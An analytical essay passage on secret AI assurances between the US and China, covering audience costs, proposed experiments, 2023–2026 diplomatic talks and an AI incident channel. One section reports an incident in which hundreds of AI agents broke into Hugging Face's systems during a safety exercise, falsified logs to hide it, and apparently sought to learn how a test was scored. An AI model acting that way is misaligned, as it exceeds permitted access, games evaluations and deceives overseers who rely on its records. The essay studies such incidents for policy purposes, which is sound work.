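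One explanation is that most senators are not experts on nuclear weapons and have to rely on others' judgement. If a hawkish president supports a treaty, they can assume it is reasonably safe. A dovish president needs a respected hawk to vouch for it, and the hawk can ask for something in return. Carter sought the support of Sam Nunn, a conservative Democrat with a strong reputation on defence, and offered increases in military spending during the debate. He came close to winning Nunn over before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Nixon also agreed to new weapons to satisfy the military, but Kissinger later wrote that the administration had been "determined to do" this anyway.

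A dove who gives a private assurance cannot openly arrange this kind of protection. If the assurance leaks, she has to defend both the promise and the secrecy without an ally whom hawkish voters trust. She could confide in a respected hawk beforehand, but he might leak the promise or ask for something in return that undermines it. For example, if a senator demanded more money for military AI in exchange for his support, the rival would have a new reason to doubt that the promise was sincere.

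A different problem for hawks is that foreigners may not believe them. Researchers tested this in two experiments on 2,186 and 2,389 American adults in April and May 2021. Participants read about a future contest in the Arctic in which Russia's leader closes some of his military bases and says he hopes to find common ground. The researchers varied whether he had a reputation for preferring military or diplomatic solutions, and whether he closed one base or most of them. The United States was the stronger Arctic power in one experiment, and Russia was in the other.

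Participants generally thought the hawk was less sincere than the dove, even when the two made the same gesture. Where the United States was stronger, they were more willing to close American bases in response to a dove than to a hawk, whether the gesture was small or large. Where Russia was stronger, they were more willing to do so for the dove only if he closed seven of his nine bases, which reversed the local balance of power. Larger gestures did not narrow the gap between hawks and doves in either experiment.

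These results and the findings on domestic opinion suggest that the leaders who risk the least at home by giving a private AI assurance may also be the least likely to be believed. A president with a harsh record on China might survive politically if news got out that he had secretly promised not to use AI against its nuclear forces. But Beijing might see the promise as a trick, and it would know that he had risked relatively little by making it. A dovish president would run a greater political risk by making the same secret promise, which by Yarhi-Milo's reasoning should make it more credible. She might, however, have more trouble getting the armed forces and Congress to accept it, and a hawkish successor could drop it.

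### From survey answers to political penalties

Nobody knows how many votes a president would lose from a half-point drop on a seven-point approval scale. Participants in these experiments read a few sentences, accept the facts they are given, and answer straight away. Real voters would hear the president's party and the opposition argue about those facts for weeks, and many would have forgotten them by the next election. Myrick expects people to criticise secrecy by the other party's president and excuse it by their own. If so, a leak might change few supporters' minds but give the president's opponents another reason to turn out against her.

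Punishment can also come from people other than voters. A defense secretary, for example, revoked General Milley's security clearance. Surveys of the public cannot measure what a party leader, a general or a prosecutor might do.

The credibility of a secret promise depends on the penalty the leader expects if it is exposed, which may differ from the one she would suffer. Myrick describes a 2012 poll in which Americans were more supportive of direct military action to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon than of covert action. The respondents may have thought covert action was less likely to work, and Myrick's experiments suggest that the public cares more about results than about secrecy. Leaders who read such polls as evidence that the public hates secrecy could therefore overestimate how badly exposure would hurt them. They would then think their secret assurances were riskier than they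 are, and a recipient who understood this would have more reason to believe those assurances.

Officials in the recipient government decide whether to believe an assurance. Political scientists have found that officials and ordinary citizens usually respond in similar ways when researchers change a detail of a story, so experiments on the public are of some use here. But an official who receives an AI assurance also has intelligence reports, colleagues with their own interests, and perhaps years of experience with the sender. All the experiments here with reported samples used Americans, so they are better evidence of what an American president risks than of how Chinese leaders would judge her promise.

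### Testing a secret AI assurance

Researchers could measure the separate penalties with one experiment. Participants would read that the United States had developed an AI system able to disable China's nuclear forces. One group would read nothing about a promise. The others would read that the president had promised China, either publicly or in a private call that newspapers later revealed, not to use the system against those forces, and that she had kept or broken the promise. Everyone would then rate the president and say how likely they were to vote for her.

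| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| A public promise that she kept, against no promise | Dislike of the concession |
| A leaked private promise that she kept, against a public one that she kept | The penalty for secrecy |
| A public promise that she broke, against a public one that she kept | The audience cost |
| A leaked private promise that she broke, against a leaked one that she kept | Whether exposure hurts more after a betrayal |

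Takei calculated that about 392 people per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small effect. Researchers would need roughly twice as many per group to test whether breaking a promise harms a president more when she made it publicly than when she made it privately, because they would be comparing two differences. With five groups, that comes to about 3,900 participants. They would need still more to vary the president's reputation as a hawk or a dove.

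The experiment should also vary whether Chinese inspectors can check the promise. If a poll asks only whether Americans support an AI agreement with China, some supporters will assume the agreement includes inspections, so the poll would not show how they feel about one that nobody can verify. Some opponents might accept limits on American AI but expect China to cheat. Pollsters could separate these views by asking how likely each country is to comply and whether people would accept the limits without any checks.

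Researchers would need a second experiment, ideally with former officials from both countries, to test whether a private assurance persuades its recipient. Each official would read that a rival's envoy had privately promised restraint, then estimate how likely the rival was to keep the promise. The researchers would vary how strong the opposition was in the rival's country and whether the envoy left a signed paper or only spoke. Yarhi-Milo's theory implies that officials should find the promise more believable when the opposition is strong and they hold the paper. If neither detail changed their estimates, it would be hard to argue that the risk of exposure makes secret promises persuasive.

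## What governments have told each other about AI, 2023 to 2026

Nobody can yet test these theories on a private AI assurance, because no government has published one along with the reply it received and a record of what it did afterward. The public record consists of summaries each government wrote for its own audience and participants' later accounts to reporters. Nearly all of it concerns the United States and China. It is fairly reliable on when officials met and what they announced, but not on what they promised each other privately.

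### Woodside and Geneva

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. The White House announced that they had agreed to address the risks of advanced AI through talks between their governments. Days before the meeting, the South China Morning Post had reported, citing unnamed sources, that the two would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads. Neither government announced such a pledge, and it is unclear whether officials ever drafted one.

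In May 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported that Xi and his foreign minister had seemed serious about setting up an emergency line for AI during a private conversation at Woodside two and a half years earlier. The account seems to rest mainly on American sources.

American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI. In public statements, both sides called the talks constructive, although the United States also complained of China's misuse of AI and China protested against American restrictions. But four attendees later told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation had treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls, the American rules that limit which advanced chips China can buy.

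American officials disagree about what this meant. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks the Chinese sincerely found loss of control a bit abstract. Their companies were focused on using AI in industry, while American ones were pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could perform any intellectual task a person can. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China was uninterested in AGI or unaware of its dangers. He points to leaders of Chinese laboratories who say they lack the computing power to keep up.

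China's emphasis on applications amounts to an unspoken assurance about what it is building, and many Americans do not believe it. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said people in the American AI industry wonder whether it is "a fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere". If Remler is right that China is short of computing power, the assurance may be true for now even if it is insincere, because China could not race at full speed. An insincere assurance would stop being true once China had enough chips.

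Chinese officials were just as suspicious. Sullivan said they "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". They had some grounds for suspicion, because the Americans were talking about shared dangers while restricting China's access to chips. The United States would have said the same things about safety if it had wanted only to hold China back.

### The promise about nuclear decisions

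On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, which makes it the clearest they have made to each other about AI.

How they reached it is much less clear. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar public commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match it. In July China suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington because of American weapons sales to Taiwan, and the talks were still frozen when Beijing accepted the sentence. The public record does not establish who proposed the wording, what China asked for in return, or whether either side explained in private how it understood the words.

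The published text of the accord covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, although the Los Angeles Times describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of their command and control. A government could let AI sort its radar data, assess whether an attack was under way and recommend targets, and still say truthfully that a person had made the decision. If that person had only a few minutes and no information except the software's assessment, they would have little real control over the decision.

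Promises of this kind are the hardest of the five to verify, and neither side can check even this narrow one. China or the United States could show visitors from the other country an officer who has to turn a key, but neither could prove that there was no other route to a launch.

The promise is probably believable anyway, because few leaders want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without them. Keeping it requires almost no sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of how either government would treat a promise that did require one.

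Sullivan called the accord "a breaking of the seal" and advised the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but found its officials "not particularly interested". Biden left office less than three months after the Lima meeting, an example of the type-shift problem in its simplest form.

### Quiet talks before the Beijing summit

Donald Trump's officials changed their minds in the spring of 2026 because of Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. According to the Los Angeles Times, people across industry and government saw the model as an unprecedented cyberweapon because of its ability to break into computer systems. Before Trump's visit to China in May, alarm in Washington and Beijing led officials to quietly discuss whether to revive the idea of an emergency channel.

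The discussions did not stay private for long. Officials told the newspaper about them in the week of the visit, and a senior official had already told reporters that the White House wanted to "open up a conversation" about a channel. The disclosures brought no obvious political penalty, but the discussions were only about how to hold talks. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal discussions with China on governing AI, so a leaked promise to limit American AI would probably have caused more trouble.

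What the summit decided about AI is hard to establish. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers Boeing aircraft, beef and rare earths, but does not mention AI. Yet Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported in July that the two governments had agreed at the summit to launch new talks on AI safety. The White House may have left out an arrangement that was unfinished or that it did not want to advertise.

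Chow also reported that former American officials defend the talks as giving Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a sensible argument to make at home, but Chinese officials can read it too, and it gives them a reason to say as little as possible about a dangerous failure in a Chinese model, much the same reason governments have for refusing weapons inspectors.

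### The September agreement

American and Chinese officials discussed AI again in September, during trade consultations ahead of Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on creating a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the Greek publication InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). No detailed account of what the two teams told each other seems to be public.

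On 25 September, the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. Beijing did not comment immediately, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, but it published its own list of results the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are so similar that officials presumably negotiated the wording.

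The most visible difference was that the American text uses "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, while the Chinese text keeps "AI". Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. China's foreign ministry answered that it respected the American wording. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* observed that China had not explicitly confirmed or denied Trump's description of the conversation.

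A disagreement over a name is harmless. But if Trump had written that Xi seemed to accept a limit on Chinese military AI, a similarly polite answer from Beijing would have left American allies unsure whether China had promised anything. Xi would also have learned that his private remarks could appear online within hours.

InfoCom reported that the governments had not given a starting date for the channel, defined which incidents would justify using it, or settled what information each would share. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that either nation would be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). This suggests that the channel is partly for each government to disclose its own incidents, as well as to raise complaints about the other's.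 He also told the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

Experts who spoke to VOA expected practical difficulties. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that if an incident affected nuclear command systems, both leaders should hear about it quickly.

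The American and Chinese armed forces are building a separate arrangement. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Defence officials held two days of talks on this in Washington in early November, but The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) described slow progress and differing views within the American administration. If an American agent entered a Chinese military network, officials might first have to work out which of the two channels to use.

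### Shenzhen and the missing November round

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The two governments' accounts of their AI discussions differed in substance, whereas in September they had differed only slightly.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue, September | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
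| Date of the next exchange, September | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Human control, November | Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must be involved in major military decisions | Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control |
| Where the November account appeared | A television interview the day after the meeting | A written summary on the day of the meeting |

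The Chinese summary, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military pledge or any reply from Trump on human control. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reported that the White House had not yet published its own summary.

Bessent's description also varied within one interview. AsiaOne quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human. Both navies would already be breaking the first version, because some warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically. The last version would let a computer choose every target once a general had started the operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to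 keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The leaders could have put a pledge in writing that day, when they issued a joint declaration with Russian President Vladimir Putin. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes the declaration's statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Korea Times lists the declaration's subjects as United Nations reform, nuclear risks, energy supplies and international courts, and does not mention military AI. Putin may have objected to including it, or Xi may never have regarded the exchange with Trump as a commitment.

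It is unclear whether the dialogue round due in November took place. VOA had reported that officials were expected to meet around the time of the APEC summit, but as of 3 December there seems to have been no public report that they did. They may have met privately, or the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the round. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the Group of 20 (G20) summit in Miami in mid-December.

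### "This was an accident, not an attack"

Whatever the dialogue achieves, the incident channel lends itself to assurances in which a government explains an incident after it happens. The recipient would have to judge separately the claims about the agent's origin, the government's innocence and the agent's shutdown, because a deliberately released agent can still be out of control.

The most informative case so far is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the company's systems during a safety exercise and tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. Someone giving an honest assurance would naturally offer logs as evidence, but these logs would have been partly false even if everyone at OpenAI was telling the truth.

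Cryptographic commitments would not solve this problem, because they would preserve any false entry the agent had written. The recipient would need records that the agent could not reach, such as a network operator's traffic data, a cloud provider's bills for computing time, or the victim's own logs. If all of these agreed with the sender's account, anyone faking the accident would have had to tamper with several organisations' records.

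An outside investigation can also help. In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. A record of that size is hard to fabricate without contradictions, although a government with good AI could generate a lot of plausible text. Beijing would also have to trust an American organisation's reading of American records, or send its own experts to read them.

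### What an early warning is worth

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, the American government could not have given an honest and well-founded explanation for at least a week after the attack.

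This affects how a recipient should treat a quick call. Suppose that out of 1,000 intrusions by foreign AI agents, 700 are accidents and 300 are deliberate attacks. If companies detect and report accidents quickly, the sender might call within a day after half of the accidents. It might also call within a day after a tenth of the attacks, to claim early that they were accidents. Of the 380 calls, 30 would follow attacks, so a call would lower the recipient's estimate of the chance of an attack from 30 to about 8 per cent.

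Suppose companies are as slow as OpenAI was in July, so that only 5 per cent of accidents lead to a call within a day. There would be 35 calls after accidents and 30 after attacks. A prompt call would then raise the estimated chance of an attack to 46 per cent, because a government that ordered the intrusion knows about it immediately, while an honest one usually does not. Triolo's requirement that companies report incidents to their governments therefore matters, because without it an early explanation could look suspicious.

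Faster reporting also makes silence more suspicious. When honest senders call after half of their accidents, silence raises the estimate of an attack to 44 per cent, since 270 of the 620 silent cases are attacks. When honest senders are slow, silence leaves the estimate at about 29 per cent. A good reporting system therefore makes a government more credible when it calls, but the government will find it harder to explain a failure to call.

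Like any damaging admission, a notice is most convincing if it arrives before the victim has detected anything. The sender should also state what it does not yet know. A minister who says "we think this is ours and will know more tomorrow" can correct herself later, but if she immediately rules out official involvement, she may have to withdraw the statement when the logs turn out to be false.

Help with containment may be more persuasive than an explanation. The sender could hand over the agent's login details, list every other system it had entered and describe the flaw it had used. An attacker that did this would usually end its own operation. But if it had already copied the data it wanted, it would lose little by helping to repair the damage. The recipient may also refuse some kinds of help. Few governments would let a rival's engineers into a hospital network that the rival's agent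 had just broken into.

Even good evidence cannot rule out one kind of deception, in which a government deliberately lets a company test dangerous agents behind weak barriers, hoping some will stray into a rival's systems. Each incident would look accidental because nobody had chosen the target. After three or four such incidents, the recipient should care less about the sender's explanations and more about whether the sender has tightened its rules on testing.

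### The balloon of 2023

China gave a public explanation of this sort in February 2023, when one of its balloons crossed Alaska, Canada and the American mainland. The Pentagon announced on 2 February that it was tracking the balloon. The next day, China's foreign ministry expressed regret and said the balloon was a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, that had blown off course. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing, and an American fighter shot the balloon down on 4 February. China's defence minister then refused a call from his American counterpart.

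The explanation was almost certainly false about the balloon's purpose but may well have been true about its route. American officials said the balloon carried equipment for intercepting communications, and investigators recovered much of it from the sea. In September 2023 General Mark Milley said that high winds had probably blown the balloon off course and that it had sent no intelligence back to China.

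American officials had little reason in February to believe the true half of a statement when they could see that the other half was false. An AI incident could easily produce the same mixture of truth and falsehood. Suppose a Chinese intelligence agency built an agent to spy on a company in a third country, and the agent spread into an American hospital. Beijing could honestly say that it had not meant to attack the hospital, but it would be tempted to add that the agent was a university research project. If American engineers then found spying tools in the agent, they would probably reject the whole account. Beijing would do better to say that the agent was Chinese, that it should not have been in the hospital, and that Beijing would not discuss its original purpose.

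Biden later said that Xi had not known where the balloon was. If so, the leader whose assurance mattered most was in a poor position to give one. The same could be true of a president whose country's agencies or companies run thousands of AI agents.

The comparison has limits. A balloon leaves wreckage, whereas an AI agent might delete itself, and a third country could plant code to make an intrusion look American or Chinese. The public could also see the balloon from the ground, which put Biden under pressure to act. If the public has not noticed an intrusion, the two governments have some time to compare evidence before politicians demand a response. The unanswered call on 4 February is perhaps the most useful warning for the new channel, which will only help if both governments answer it.

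### Competition around the talks

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. According to Head Topics, shipments of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences, but companies based in the United States are exempt. The rules took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times (*China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*).

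China's Commerce Ministry said the rules violated understandings between Trump and Xi. The Straits Times interprets this as a reference to their trade truce, but outsiders cannot check the accusation against everything the two leaders said to each other. A dispute over a private AI assurance would look much the same, with one government citing an understanding, the other denying that it covered the case, and neither publishing the conversation.

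Beijing reacted mildly. On 24 November it extended a pause on its own export restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said China recognised that American agencies have "different practices" and was showing "some patience". He was attributing an apparent breach to divisions in Washington. China would have to reason in a similar way to accept that an American AI intrusion was an accident. But Xi's patience is uncertain evidence of trust, because he also had political reasons to want stable relations before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027.

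The Republican Party's defeat in the November midterm elections strengthened calls from China hawks for tighter measures, according to The Straits Times. In theory, that gave Beijing more leverage over Trump, because exposing a private promise would hurt him more, but it also made his promises harder to carry out. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University was optimistic, telling Global Times that the result had not altered Trump's basic approach to China (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

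Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge", they would never have a problem (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). That assurance expires when Trump's term ends in January 2029, and an AI system that worries China may not exist until after that.

American officials have been much firmer about what they will not do. After the September summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. In June, Bessent said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026). At a press conference in November, Trump offered to work with China on safeguards but also said, "Whoever wins SI wins."

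Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told *Global Times* that Washington seemed to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while it kept its technological advantage. His description fits what Bessent and Trump have said in public. *Global Times* is state-controlled, so his comment is better evidence of what Beijing was willing to publish than of what Chinese officials believe in private.

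These refusals make it unlikely that Washington will promise China to limit what it builds, but they do less to discredit an American claim that an incident was an accident. To accept that an American agent escaped by mistake, China would have to believe that the Americans were careless, which is quite likely when a country is hurrying to win a race. The same hurry could also make a deliberate intrusion seem plausible, though, especially if the agent had entered a Chinese AI laboratory.

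Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, gave a broader assurance in public on 1 December. The Korea Times quotes him as saying that the United States was not pursuing "the strangulation of China" or regime change, although it would insist on a favourable balance of power in the region. He said he thought the Chinese understood this. Colby says he speaks directly with his Chinese counterparts, so he may have told them the same thing privately, but only they know whether they believed him. The November chip rules give them evidence against his assurance.

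Some of the suspicion concerns companies, which Washington has occasionally distinguished from the state. In April 2026 a White House office accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale by training on their outputs, but according to the Los Angeles Times, its memo did not accuse Beijing of endorsing this. Having made that distinction about Chinese companies helps the United States if it wants China to accept that an American company can break into a foreign network without government orders.

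### Experts and allies

Some of the most candid exchanges may have taken place outside government. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that staff from the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts secretly in Geneva in July and October 2023, with the knowledge of officials on both sides. The disclosure caused little controversy. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing called for red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval.

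None of these people could make promises for a government, but they could discuss what would count as proof, which officials find awkward. For example, American and Chinese engineers could agree in advance which records each side would need to see after an accident, without either government admitting that it expected to cause one. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported that experts met at Brookings again in October 2026 to suggest practical steps for the official dialogue. Chinese participants in such meetings often have ties to the state, so their views may reach officials quickly, but Americans may have trouble telling their personal opinions from the official line.

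The public record appears to contain no private assurances about AI between allies. Allies share intelligence and test results through established channels, and they have less reason to leak what they hear. The most likely occasion for such an assurance was the breach of an Australian government health data portal, which Australia attributed to an OpenAI agent, according to VOA. American officials may have called Australian officials to say that nobody in Washington had ordered the breach, or they may have thought an ally did not need to be told.
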